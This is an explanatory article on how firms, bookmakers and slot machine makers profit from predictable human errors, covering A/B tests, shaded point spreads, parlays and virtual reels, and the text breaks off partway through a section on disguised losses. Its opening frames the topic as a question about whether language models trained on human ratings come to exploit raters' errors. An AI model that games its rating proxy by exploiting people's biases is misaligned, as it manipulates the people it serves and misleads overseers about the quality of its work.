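# How businesses profit from predictable human errors, and what this suggests about AI trained on human feedback

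## What does it mean to exploit a predictable human error?

A predictable bias is an error in judgement or choice that many people make in the same direction, which lets others anticipate it. Psychologists have documented several dozen since the early 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began publishing experiments on how people judge probabilities. The shared direction matters because if some shoppers guess a price too high and others too low, their mistakes roughly cancel out and a shop can gain little from them. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2014) gives the example that shoppers see $9.99 as closer to nine dollars than to ten, so shops set prices at $9.99. Bookmakers, casinos and social media companies have made a lot of money from shared errors, and researchers now ask whether AI systems trained to win human approval end up doing something similar.

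One of the three biases that matter most in those businesses is that people give small chances more weight than they deserve. A $1 ticket with a one-in-1,000 chance of paying $500 returns 50 cents on average, but a buyer who treats the chance as one in 400 will value the ticket at $1.25 and think it cheap.

People also misjudge their own future behavior. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Over the course of their membership, they lost about $600 each. The most likely explanation is that they expected to go more often than they did.

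People also act on impulse against their own plans, like the smoker who means to quit tomorrow, or someone who means to use a phone for five minutes and puts it down after forty. Such people may have all the facts right but still fail when they have to choose.

Someone or something has to find an error before anyone can profit from it, and an optimizer can do this without understanding people. An optimizer is any process that keeps what raises a score. Examples include a firm that tries two designs and keeps the one that earns more, a market in which less profitable firms close, and a learning algorithm. The score is usually a proxy objective, a stand-in used because a firm can measure revenue, clicks or ratings but cannot directly measure what its customers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce answers that people rate highly, and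 the rating is the proxy.

An exploit is a practice that raises the optimizer's score through a person's error and that the person would reject if they understood it. A bakery that sells good bread at a fair price is not exploiting anyone, because it raises its revenue without relying on an error. A $9.99 price tag does rely on an error, but most shoppers who learn of the trick keep buying, so it is at best a weak example. An exploit does not require lying. Posner (2016), in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, similarly describes manipulation as a transfer from victim to manipulator without explicit fraud or coercion, and argues that the law should leave it alone where it does no harm. Posner's manipulator acts on purpose, but an exploit can also arise without anyone intending it.

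### How an exploit gets found

The most obvious way to exploit a predictable error is to learn of a bias and deliberately build a practice around it. *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (Hanson and Kysar, 1999) describes a public health study by the psychologists Neil Weinstein and William Klein, who tested messages meant to reduce people's undue optimism about their own health. Some of the messages increased it. People who saw a list of worst-case risk factors, or a picture of a high-risk person, concluded that they themselves were doing rather well. The maker of a risky product who had read the study could print such a message on the packet to make customers more optimistic about their own risk.

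Competition can also lead businesses to exploit predictable errors without anyone having read a study of them. Suppose ten gyms set their contracts by guesswork, and one happens on a monthly fee with a tedious cancellation procedure. It earns more and opens branches, and its rivals copy it or close. The owner may believe that members like the convenience of a monthly fee.

Firms also use automated tests, such as the A/B test, in which a website shows each visitor one of two versions at random and software compares the scores. They rely on these tests because their own guesses are poor. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. On the company's property site, staff tested six designs for a "find a home" box, and the winner raised revenue per user by almost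 10%.

Consider an invented case. A firm tries a new label on a button, with 100,000 visitors in each group. The old label draws clicks from 10.0% of them and the new one from 10.5%, or 10,000 clicks against 10,500. Two groups of that size would differ a little by luck alone, and the standard error measures how much. For a share p among n people, the squared standard error is p(1 − p)/n, and for the gap between two groups the squares add up:

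√(0.100 × 0.900 / 100,000 + 0.105 × 0.895 / 100,000) ≈ 0.00136

The gap of 0.005 is about 3.7 standard errors. If the labels performed equally well, luck would produce a gap that large in roughly one of every four thousand tests. The usual threshold is about two standard errors, so the firm adopts the new label.

Suppose the old label read "Start paid trial", the new one reads "Continue", and all 500 extra clicks came from people who thought the button led to the next page of a form. Every number above would be the same, because the software counts clicks without recording why people clicked. A larger sample would only make the firm more confident of its gain. To discover the mistake, someone would have to measure something else, such as cancellations, or ask the people who clicked what they thought they were agreeing to.

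Microsoft once did something close to this by accident. A bug in an experiment on Bing, its search engine, gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People searched again because their first search had failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked good compared with the results. Kohavi and colleagues remark that if those were the right measures for judging experiments, Microsoft would degrade its search engine on purpose. They recommend using sessions per user as the main measure instead, reasoning that satisfied users come back.

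The engineers knew about the bug, but they might have taken a deliberate redesign with the same figures for a success. This happened at Amazon, where pop-up advertisements won their A/B tests. Greg Linden (2012), who worked there, recalls that the advertisements stayed up for months before staff could show that the pop-ups made customers less happy and reduced revenue in the long run. Neither case strictly involved a bias, since a person who searches again after bad results has made no mistake. But in both, the score went up while customers got something worse, and a design that exploits a predictable error can pass a test in the same way.

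### The argument that competition rewards exploits

The legal scholars Hanson and Kysar argued for the competitive route in 1999. Other scholars of product safety law had been debating whether consumers overestimate or underestimate product risks. Hanson and Kysar thought psychology could not settle the debate, because the biases work in opposite directions. A shopper may ignore a risk printed as a statistic but overreact to the same risk on the television news, and nobody can predict which effect will be larger.

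Hanson and Kysar then argue that sellers will exploit whichever biases make a product's danger look small, because sellers choose the wording, packaging and advertising and gain when buyers think the danger is small. They compare the seller to a psychologist running a survey, where predicting whether respondents will fall for a trick of wording depends on knowing who wrote the questions. Manufacturers don't need a psychologist's training to do this, they argue, because firms that stumble on a profitable bias outgrow the others until "only firms that capitalize on consumer cognitive anomalies survive". Their companion article (1999) gathers evidence from petrol stations, supermarkets and, above all, the cigarette industry.

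That conclusion seems stronger than the argument for it. It holds only if exploiting customers is more profitable than competing honestly, and if customers neither learn from experience nor move to a rival who warns them. Hanson and Kysar call the outcome inevitable, yet they decline to present their own examples as firm predictions of what manufacturers will do. Economists who model hidden charges have since identified conditions under which a rival gains nothing by exposing those charges.

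Akerlof and Shiller (2015) brought a similar argument to a wider public in *Phishing for Phools*. By "phishing" they mean getting people to do what serves the phisherman and not the target. Their reasoning starts from the standard idea that in a market at equilibrium, no chance of unusual profit stays open for long. In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof applied this idea to human error, saying that some investors will look for ways to profit from human weaknesses and will put their money where they find them. One of the book's examples is Cinnabon, a chain that draws customers in with the smell of its cinnamon rolls. Akerlof and Shiller write that if Cinnabon had not done this, someone else would sooner or later have had a similar idea (quoted in Econlib's sceptical review, *Phools and Their Money*).

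Plenty of people know exactly what a cinnamon roll is and want one, so selling it may not be an exploit. Akerlof and Shiller answer that people have two sets of tastes, one for what would really make their lives better and another that determines what they actually choose. They picture the second as a monkey on the shoulder. That may be right, but an outsider needs some way to tell the two apart. A largely admiring review in The New York Review of Books objects that the idea is vague, that people may simply love cake, and that it would be better to name particular biases and test whether companies take advantage of them. *Phorced to phish*, a formal treatment of the same equilibrium, argues that it can even benefit consumers.

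Calo extended Hanson and Kysar's argument to digital selling. An ordinary shop has to work with the biases that most of its customers share, but a website keeps a record of each customer, controls everything that customer sees, and can choose when to make an offer. A firm could therefore search its records for occasions when customers departed from their usual behaviour in a way that earned it money, note the circumstances, and wait for them to recur. It would not need to know why the pattern held. In Calo's hypothetical example, a jeweller could simply use people's tendency to pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut. The error would not have to be common either, as long as one person made it regularly.

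Calo's argument was mostly a forecast. He conceded in 2014 that the gains to firms had so far been marginal, such as a slightly higher price or an impulse purchase. In a published reply, Vladeck accepted most of the argument but thought that some risks might prove milder than Calo feared, and that regulators could do more with their existing powers.

### Telling an exploit from a taste

*Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) quotes David Forman, head of research at the American Gaming Association, on sports betting: "It is not an investment, it's an entertainment option." By that argument, losing $20 on bets is no more a mistake than spending $20 at the cinema. Whether a practice exploits an error depends on what people would do if they understood the practice. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers use four indirect tests.

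Comparing people's forecasts with their outcomes can reveal a predictable error. Brown and colleagues linked surveys of frequent American sports bettors (444, according to their 2026 policy brief) to the bettors' real accounts. The average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents for every dollar staked. Enjoyment of betting cannot explain that gap, because someone who accepted losses in exchange for entertainment would still forecast them. In *The Magic of the Game* (2025), Chegere, Falco and colleagues found a related error in Tanzania, where regular bettors rated sports bets as more likely to win than draws of balls from an urn with identical odds.

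However, a wrong forecast may not be the reason for someone's choice. Some of those bettors might stake just as much after learning that their forecasts were wrong. A product can also exploit an error even when its users forecast accurately. Brown and colleagues cite research in which lottery players did not, on average, overestimate their returns, but players can know the odds and still give the jackpot too much weight. Similarly, someone may predict exactly how long they will scroll tonight and still wish that they wouldn't.

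Researchers can compare stated preference, what people say they want, with revealed preference, what they appear to want based only on what they do. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements. About 42% wanted no change in their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Revealed preference alone would count all of their phone use as wanted. But stated preferences can be unreliable, because people may report the wish that sounds respectable, or regret in the morning an evening that they would happily repeat. A gap between what people say and what they do is evidence that they are conflicted, but it doesn't show which preference to believe.

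When people say they want to cut back, the claim is more credible if they will pay for help doing so. Allcott and colleagues gave some participants an optional tool for setting daily limits, after which the phone blocked the app, and 89% used it. Their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and on average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People content with their habits would have little reason to pay for it. Brown and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same kind when they offered bettors a bonus for betting less. The bettors would pay 12% more for this offer than they would have if they had no self-control problems.

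This test can miss people who have a weakness and pick out people who don't. People who are unaware of a weakness will pay nothing to guard against it, and *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), the journal article on the phone experiment, reports that participants were partly unaware of theirs. Others know their weakness but still want to keep their options open. *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) shows in theory that people with limited self-control will often refuse to restrict their future choices when the future is somewhat uncertain. Many of the bettors who admitted to a problem did decline to set a limit. Carrera and colleagues also offered 1,292 gym members contracts for going more and contracts for going less, and many took up both kinds, though they can hardly have needed both. Some presumably misjudged the offer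 or wanted to please the experimenters.

Disclosure is the test closest to the definition of an exploit, because we tell people what is going on and see whether they carry on. But people can receive information without understanding what it means for them. Brown and colleagues showed some bettors a summary of their past wins and losses, as some betting companies now do, and on average the bettors' forecasts of their future results did not fall. They already had a fair idea of what they had lost, but expected to do better from then on. It would have been wrong to read the unchanged forecasts as an informed taste for betting. Disclosure also does little for people whose problem is impulse, since smokers can read the warning on the packet and still smoke. And if Hanson and Kysar are right about television news, a vivid enough warning will scare off some people whose choice was sound.

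Even when the tests agree, they rarely settle whether a whole product is exploitative. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of their participants' social media use and that American users lose roughly $20 billion a year as a result. They also cite estimates that Americans gain from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year from a single platform. People can use a product more than they would like and still be much better off with it than without it, so a charge of exploitation has to name a particular practice, such as a type of bet or a notification, and the error that makes it profitable.

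## How do bookmakers profit from bettors' mistakes?

A bookmaker can make money without anyone making a mistake, because it charges a commission. In American football, the most common bet uses a point spread, a head start the bookmaker gives the weaker team (the underdog). Suppose the home team is the favourite by 3 points. A bet on the home team wins if that team wins by more than 3, and a bet on the visitors wins if they win or lose by less than 3. If the home team wins by exactly 3, everyone gets their stake back. A good spread gives both bets about an even chance.

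Bookmakers take their commission out of the payouts. Whichever team customers pick, they pay $110 if they lose and collect $100 if they win. With one customer on each side, the bookmaker takes $110 from the loser, gives $100 to the winner and keeps $10, whichever team wins. For decades, most economists who wrote about betting assumed that bookmakers set each spread to bring in equal money on both teams. Such a bookmaker has to predict how people will bet, but earns no more when they bet badly.

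Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, argued that bookmakers earn more by deliberately setting slightly wrong spreads. The paper, published in a journal in 2004, presents a simple model of how this works and unusual data on who bets on what.

### Shading the spread

Suppose most bettors would back the favourite at a fair spread of 3 points. The bookmaker can set the spread at 3.5 instead. Many will still back the favourite, and they will lose a little more often than they win.

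How much this earns depends on the share of the money that goes on the favourite, f, and the favourite's chance of beating the spread, p. Bets on the favourite lose with probability 1 − p and bets on the underdog lose with probability p, so the share of all bets that lose is

f(1 − p) + (1 − f)p = f + p − 2pf

Take the $100 that a bettor hopes to win as one unit, and call the commission v, which is 0.1 at the usual price. The bookmaker collects 1 + v units on each losing bet and pays out 1 unit on each winning bet. Its expected profit per unit bet is therefore

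(1 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − (1 − f − p + 2pf) = (2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1

At a fair spread, p is 0.5, so half of all bets lose whatever f is, and the profit is 2.1 × 0.5 − 1, or 5.0%. Customers put up $110 for each unit, so this is a hold of about 4.5% of the money staked. If two-thirds of the money goes on the favourite and its chance drops two percentage points to 48%, then 50.7% of bets lose and the profit rises to 6.4%, an increase of more than a quarter.

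The bookmaker can't push this very far, because a worse price drives people to the other side. In an invented example, 70% of the money would go on the favourite at a fair spread, and each percentage point off the favourite's chance moves 5% of the money to the underdog. At a 48% chance, the favourite still draws 60% of the money and the profit is 5.8%. At 46%, the money is evenly split and the profit falls back to 5.0%. A bookmaker facing these customers would stop about halfway to an even split, with more of the money still on the favourite.

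Skilled bettors limit how far a bookmaker can shade the spread. Someone who risks 110 to win 100 breaks even by winning 110/210, or 52.4%, of their bets. If favourites beat the spread less than 47.6% of the time, anyone could make money by always betting on underdogs. A bookmaker that shades the spread also has to know the fair spread, or its customers may profit instead.

### What the contest data showed

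Betting firms publish their spreads but have usually not disclosed how much money is bet on each side. Levitt instead used data from a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001–02 season of the National Football League (NFL). The 285 entrants paid $250 each and picked five games a week against the spread for 17 weeks. Their fees made up the prize money, and the winner received 60% of it. The entrants made 19,770 picks on 242 games.

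In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks fell on one side. Favourites drew 60.6% of picks overall and 68.2% when they were the visiting team. A bookmaker who wanted equal money on both sides could easily have corrected for this, since everybody knows which team is the favourite and where the game is. Yet in 90% of games the spread at kickoff was within a point of Tuesday's.

The model also implies that popular teams should do badly against the spread, and they did. Over 21 seasons and almost 4,800 games, favourites beat the spread 48.2% of the time and visiting favourites 46.7%. Bets against visiting favourites would have won 53.3% of the time, just over the break-even rate. So bookmakers seem to have shaded the spread about as far as they safely could, and slightly further for visiting favourites.

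From these patterns, Levitt calculated that bettors should win 49.45% of their bets, which would raise the bookmaker's profit by 23%, from 5.0% to 6.16% per unit. The added risk is small because the results of different games are largely independent. With 63% of the money on teams that win 48% of the time, a bookmaker would have a losing season less than once in a hundred years.

The 23% is an expected gain, though, and it did not appear in the contest results. The entrants won 50.1% of their picks, and a bookmaker taking those picks as bets would have earned about 4.8% per unit, slightly less than from a balanced book. Levitt calculated the 23% by assuming that a particular team's popularity is unrelated to whether it will beat the spread. The data neither confirm nor rule out this assumption.

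### How well has the finding held up?

One obvious weakness is that the entrants paid once and risked nothing more on any pick, as Paul and Weinbach objected in 2007 in *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?* They added that many regular bettors stake more than $250 in a week. They collected the share of dollars bet on each side at a large online bookmaker for all 256 games of the 2006 regular season, and found the imbalance there too. By their estimates, a home team favoured by 7 points drew about 61% of the money, and a visiting team favoured by 7 drew about 77%. When at least 70% of the money was on the favourite, the underdog beat the spread in 66 games out of 103.

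That was one good season for underdogs. Paul and Weinbach note that betting on every home underdog the year before would have lost a lot of money. They suggest the bias survives partly because few people have the funds to get through such a losing season, and those who do can find better investments. Bookmakers can also refuse bets they don't like.

Humphreys (2010), in *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits*, used betting volumes from four online bookmakers and found significant imbalances in nine out of ten NFL games. In simulations, the unbalanced betting was profitable for bookmakers across three seasons, but it beat a perfectly balanced book in only one of them. This fits Levitt's claim that bookmakers don't try to balance the money bet on each side, but it is much weaker support for the claim that they gain a lot by not doing so.

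The strongest evidence against Levitt's result is *The Sensitivity of Findings of Expected Bookmaker Profitability* (Krieger, Fodor and Stevenson, 2013), which repeated his analysis on a similar contest from 2004 to 2010 and found a far smaller increase in profit. Favourites may also have stopped doing so badly against the spread. The sports statistics blog Inpredictable reached a similar conclusion in *Home underdogs are no longer a good bet* (2013). The 23% gain is probably best read as an estimate for one period, not as what shading earns bookmakers in general.

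It is also unclear whether backing favourites is a mistake. Levitt says in a footnote that people may get more enjoyment from betting on the better team, in which case accepting a slightly worse price could be rational. Similarly, Paul and Weinbach say that people prefer to bet on a high total score, perhaps because it is more fun to cheer for touchdowns than for punts.

Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, had football fans wager over $20,000 during a season against spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage. The fans picked favourites more often than underdogs, even when they knew about the disadvantage, and the habit grew stronger as the season went on. But when the researchers asked for the expected margin of victory instead, the crowd's estimates were unbiased, so the fans were not overrating the favourites. Simmons and Nelson (2006),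 in *Intuitive Confidence*, suggest that people trust intuitive answers because they come to mind easily. The fans could easily answer who would win, and this seems to have kept them from considering whether that team would win by enough to cover the spread.

This makes error more likely, though it doesn't exclude pleasure, since someone who enjoys backing favourites would also ignore a warning about the price.

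### Why longshots are poor value

Many bets have no point spread. The bookmaker offers odds on each player or team to win, and a $1 bet on an unlikely winner, a longshot, might return $5 or $50. Bets on longshots lose more per dollar than bets on favourites, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. Researchers have found it at racetracks since 1949, and more recently in European football and tennis. Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favorite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, shows it in 56,004 professional tennis matches between 2011 and 2022. Bettors lost more per dollar the less likely a player was to win. This does not contradict Levitt, because a point spread gives both sides close to an even chance and so leaves no longshot to bet on.

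The most obvious explanation for the longshot bias is that people give small chances too much weight. But they might also enjoy the thrill of a big win and know what it costs them, in which case the bias would be a preference rather than a mistake. The economist Hyun Song Shin offers a third explanation, that bookmakers are protecting themselves against customers with inside information. A bookmaker loses most to these customers when they back a longshot, so it keeps the odds on longshots low.

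Whelan argues that where bookmakers compete, neither error nor taste can explain the pattern. At many racetracks, bets go into a pool that the winners share, so heavy betting on a longshot automatically lowers its payout. Bookmakers who quote fixed odds set the payouts themselves. If one offers poor odds on longshots because customers will accept them, a rival can offer slightly better odds and take the business. In theory, this continues until bookmakers earn no more than a normal profit on any bet.

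Whelan's own explanation starts from bettors who disagree but are right on average. Suppose a favourite has an 80% chance of winning and the bookmaker needs 5% to cover its costs and profit. A $1 bet on the favourite then returns $1.19 if it wins, and a $1 bet on the longshot returns $4.75 if it wins. Backing the favourite looks worthwhile only to people who put its chance above 84.2%, which is 4.2 points too high. Backing the longshot looks worthwhile to anyone who puts the favourite's chance below 78.9%, which is only about one point too low. If opinions range evenly from 70% to 90%, 29% of people back the favourite and 44% back the longshot.

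The bookmaker now stands to lose heavily if the longshot wins. For every 100 potential customers with a dollar each, it takes in $73 and pays out about $34 if the favourite wins or $209 if the longshot does. A bookmaker that dislikes this risk will cut the odds on the longshot and improve those on the favourite, and so will its rivals. When Whelan simulates this with a realistic level of risk aversion, bettors' losses at different odds look much like those in the tennis data.

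If Whelan is right, the extra loss on longshots compensates the bookmaker for risk and isn't an exploit. The weak point is the assumption that bookmakers worry about the risk of each game separately. A firm that takes bets on thousands of matches can expect most of the swings in its results to cancel out, as they do in Levitt's calculation for a football season. Whelan replies in effect that real bookmakers do worry about risk, since they cut the odds on popular bets and cap stakes. Both mechanisms could be at work, so the bias alone doesn't show that bookmakers are profiting from people's poor grasp of small chances.

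### How parlays multiply the margin

A parlay is a single bet on several outcomes, called "legs", that pays only if all of them happen. At the standard price, a $1 bet on an even chance returns $1.91 if it wins, where a fair bet would return $2. A parlay multiplies the payouts of its legs, so this shortfall compounds. A $1 parlay on four independent even chances returns 1.909⁴, or $13.28, if it wins. The chance of winning all four is one in 16, so a fair bet would return $16, and the bookmaker's hold is 17%.

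| Legs | Chance of winning | Fair return on $1 | Return at standard price | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | $2.00 | $1.91 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | $4.00 | $3.64 | 8.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | $16.00 | $13.28 | 17.0% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | $256.00 | $176.45 | 31.1% |

The same numbers also have an innocent explanation. A $1 four-leg parlay works like betting $1 on one game and, after each win, putting the whole payout on the next. The bettor stakes an average of about $3.74 across the four games, and the bookmaker's usual 4.5% of that is 17 cents. Someone who wants a small chance of a large win, and knows that it costs 17 cents on the dollar, has no reason to complain.

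Bettors may well not know whether a bet is fairly priced. Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), a policy brief, points out that betting apps show what a bet would pay but not the probability of winning or the firm's expected cut. Same-game parlays are even harder to judge. One of the brief's examples combines a Seahawks win in the Super Bowl with more than 45.5 total points and at least three interceptions of the other team's quarterback. These outcomes tend to occur together, so a customer can't find the fair price by multiplying the separate odds.

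Parlays now bring in most of sportsbooks' revenue in the states that report them separately. *Sportsbooks Spent The Summer Slamming Bettors* (Altruda, 2025) combines reports from six states for May to August 2025. Parlays made up 29.2% of the $11.08 billion staked and 59.8% of the $1.22 billion that operators kept. Operators kept 22.6% of the money staked on parlays and about 6.3% of the money staked on other bets. At the standard price per leg, 22.6% would correspond to a parlay of five or six legs. The Stanford IFDM brief, citing The Washington Post, puts parlays at 25–35% of stakes and 60–75% of revenue.

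Some of that summer's profit was luck. Bookmakers in the same six states had kept 18.4% of parlay stakes a year earlier, and parlays' share of all stakes had hardly grown since. Still, the difference between the share they keep on parlays and on other bets is far larger than what they could gain by shading a point spread. Earning it also takes no forecasting skill, because the margin compounds with each bet added to the parlay, whichever teams people pick.

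### What bettors expect and what they get

Whether parlays exploit an error depends on what people believe when they place them. The field experiment by Brown and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, gives the best evidence. They advertised on social media in spring 2024 for people who bet on sports at least weekly and had staked $100 or more in the past month. Participants answered three surveys over two months. Of the 2,062 people who agreed to take part, 444 were in the final sample. They were 96% male and mostly well-off graduates, and they scored better on questions about how gambling works than weekly sports bettors in general. Their errors are therefore probably smaller than a typical regular bettor's.

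Participants expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar. Boasting probably doesn't explain the gap, because paying people for accurate forecasts didn't change their answers. They hadn't forgotten their losses either, since they recalled doing slightly worse than they had. 39% said they bet partly to win money on average.

The errors varied a lot. Brown and colleagues estimate that 9% of participants were too pessimistic and that 10% overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents on the dollar. The best predictor of a participant's error was the share of their money they bet on parlays. Those who bet heavily on parlays overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than those who did not, because they lost much more but forecast only slightly lower returns. Long odds alone don't explain this, because parlays still went with larger errors when the researchers compared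 bets with similar odds. This suggests that people have trouble combining several probabilities into one. It is also possible that optimistic people are drawn to parlays. Bookmakers profit in either case, but the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

The researchers used a bonus for betting less to measure self-control. It paid $6 for every $10 that people cut from their average daily betting over 30 days, up to a maximum. A $10 daily cut is $300 over the period, so the bonus was worth 2 cents for each dollar not bet. Participants chose between the bonus and various sums of cash, which showed how much they valued the bonus.

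The bonus paid a maximum of $27.75 on average, minus 2 cents for every dollar a participant went on to bet. Brown and colleagues estimated that this deduction, allowing for the betting people would give up, would cost someone happy with their own betting $12.03, so that person would value the bonus at $15.72. Participants valued it at $17.58, which means they would pay $1.86 to have their future selves bet less. They expected the bonus to cut their betting by $274, so this premium comes to about 0.7 cents per dollar, less than a tenth of the error in their forecasts. Participants also did not underestimate how much they would bet, so there was no sign of a larger weakness that they had failed to notice.

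The main problem in this sample was false hope about winning. The study was too small to examine people with a serious gambling addiction, so the result may not apply to them.

### Do safer-gambling tools help?

Betting companies offer tools that are supposed to correct both problems, and Brown and colleagues tested two of them on randomly chosen halves of the sample. One of them, the report of past wins and losses, was modelled on a feature of the DraftKings app and left average forecasts unchanged. Individual bettors did lower their forecasts by about 0.09 cents for each cent per dollar by which their record was worse than they had thought. But the bettors who were most wrong about the future were no more wrong about the past than other bettors, so the report did not correct the worst forecasts.

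The other tool was a weekly limit on stakes. Participants in this group had to enter a limit for each account, but could type in $9,999,999 if they didn't want one. The limits they chose would have cut betting by about 3%. Removing self-control problems altogether would have cut it by an estimated 7.7%. Many people seem to have been reluctant to limit themselves because they weren't sure how much they would want to bet in the weeks ahead.

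The Stanford IFDM brief calls both tools "largely ineffective", which seems a little harsh on the limits. They helped some people with self-control problems, and hardly anyone else set a limit low enough to restrict their betting. But the researchers required people to make a choice and gave them video instructions. DraftKings told the Massachusetts regulator that fewer than 5% of its users there set any limits.

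The experiment also supported the view that betting is entertainment. About 81% of participants said betting made sports more fun to watch. The researchers also asked how much people would have to be paid to give up their betting apps for 30 days. The answers implied that betting was worth more to them, on average, than their overoptimism cost them, so a complete ban would have left this group worse off.

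### Heavy bettors and targeted offers

Bookmakers get most of their revenue from a small group of customers. Brown and colleagues cite David Forrest and Ian McHale's analysis of British data, in which the top 5% of bettors accounted for 64% of revenue. In Brown and colleagues' own sample, the median participant staked $153 a week, and more than a quarter staked over $1,000.

In the experiment, the people who bet the most were less overoptimistic on average than the rest, which suggests that bookmakers don't make most of their money from the people with the worst judgement. The loss of 7.5 cents is an average over people, and weighting it by dollars bet would show a smaller error. A large stake is also weak evidence of whether someone can afford it. The University of Michigan (2026) reports that bettors with low savings, past overdrafts and heavier debts spend twice the share of their income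 on sports gambling that more comfortable bettors do. They bear a heavier burden, but that doesn't mean they bring in more of the revenue.

A bookmaker that knows its customers can also set different odds for each of them. Levitt describes research by the economist Koleman Strumpf, who studied records seized from illegal bookmakers. Some New York customers always bet on the Yankees, the local baseball team. The bookmakers knew this and regularly gave them much worse odds than other customers. Loyalty to a team is a preference rather than a mistake, but these customers might well have objected if they had known that others were getting better odds.

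Betting apps keep far better records than those bookmakers did, so they are well suited to the personal targeting that Calo warned about. Much of the known promotion is still aimed at everyone. American sportsbooks spent $1.2 billion on advertising in 2024, according to Nielsen figures in the Stanford IFDM brief, and they promote parlays heavily during games. But they could easily aim such offers at individuals. A history of parlay betting is the best predictor of overoptimism that Brown and colleagues found, so a firm that sent parlay bonuses to customers who had used them before would tend to reach those with the most mistaken forecasts.

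## How do slot machines keep people playing while they lose?

A sports bettor can at least look up how the teams have played to help judge whether a price is fair, but a slot machine player has nothing to look up. Software sets the odds, and the reels can give a badly wrong idea of them. Slot machines are a large business. Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, cite official figures for Nevada, where about 167,000 machines took in $7.08 billion in a year, or some $42,000 per machine and 63% of the state's casino revenue.

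### Reels that don't show the odds

On an old mechanical machine, a reel was equally likely to stop at any of its positions, so the reels fixed the odds. With three reels of 20 positions, the rarest combination came up once in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20) spins. A casino that paid more than 8,000 coins for it would lose money on that prize alone. Manufacturers could offer bigger jackpots by adding reels or positions, but players thought larger machines gave them a worse chance.

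Inge Telnaes (1984), in *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator*, patented a way to make a slot machine's odds differ from those its physical reels suggest. The software draws a random number from a list, now known as a virtual reel, that is longer than the physical reel. Each number corresponds to one position on the physical reel, and several numbers can share a position. The machine then turns the reel to the matching position. In Telnaes's example, two of the 22 positions on the physical reel show a cherry, which suggests a chance of 9.1%. But only three of the virtual reel's 44 numbers lead to a cherry, so the true chance is 6.8%. By assigning most of the numbers to blanks, a designer can make a jackpot as rare as the casino likes without changing anything the player sees.

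The patent lists several benefits, including cheaper manufacturing and protection against tampering. Telnaes also wrote that players' impressions could matter more than published odds, so a machine should, within the law, be "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

The random number generator runs even when nobody is playing. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reports that it produces about 1,000 values a second, and that the machine uses whichever one is current when the player bets. The Arizona Department of Gaming describes the spinning that follows as "purely for show".

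Harrigan, in *Slot machine structural characteristics* (2007), calculated how much a slot machine's actual odds can differ from the odds its reels appear to show. The example game, which a trade magazine writer invented to teach technicians, has 22 positions on each physical reel and 64 on each virtual reel. Payback is the average share of stakes that a game returns to players, and hold is the share it keeps, so a game with a payback of 92.5% has a hold of 7.5%.

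| | If the visible reels set the odds | With the virtual reels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the top prize | 1 in 1,331 | 1 in 21,845 |
| Payback, betting one coin | 184.5% | 85.6% |
| Payback, betting three coins | 297.2% | 92.5% |

Players don't work out a payback percentage while the reels spin, and they know that casinos make money, so they don't believe the figures in the middle column. But they could still easily think that the top symbol is common because they see it roll past so often.

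Designers record the real odds in a PAR sheet (short for probability accounting report), which lists the symbols on each reel, the prizes and the payback. Manufacturers don't publish these sheets, so Harrigan and Dixon used Ontario's freedom of information law to obtain 23 of them, covering four games in use there, for *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play* (2009). The two games with physical reels had virtual reels of 72 and 256 stops. The two video games didn't need virtual reels, because a reel drawn on a screen can be as long as the designer wants.

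The sheets also showed that Ontario had approved several versions of the same game. Two versions of the video slot game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania looked identical, but one had a payback of 96.2% and the other 85%. At $1 a spin, $10 would last an average of 263 spins on the first and 67 on the second. Yet people would struggle to notice the difference by playing. In *Government Sanctioned "Tight" and "Loose" Slot Machines*, Harrigan and Dixon (2010) simulated 2,000 first-time players who each brought $100 and played until it was gone, on either an 85% or a 98% version of one game. The median player's experience was much the same on both, probably because most of the extra money from the 98% version went to a few players with large wins.

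### Losses disguised as wins

Video slot machines let people bet on many lines at once. The lines run straight or zigzag across the screen, and each is in effect a separate small bet. Suppose someone plays 20 lines at 5 cents each, or $1 in total. If one line pays 30 cents and the other 19 pay nothing, the player has lost 70 cents. The machine still outlines the matching symbols, plays a tune and counts up a 30-cent "win", and a typical screen never shows the net result.

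Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues checked all 259,440,000 possible results of the slot machine Lobstermania to see how often it presents a loss as a win (*Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, 2010).

| Lines played | Stake back or better | Loss disguised as a win | Nothing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
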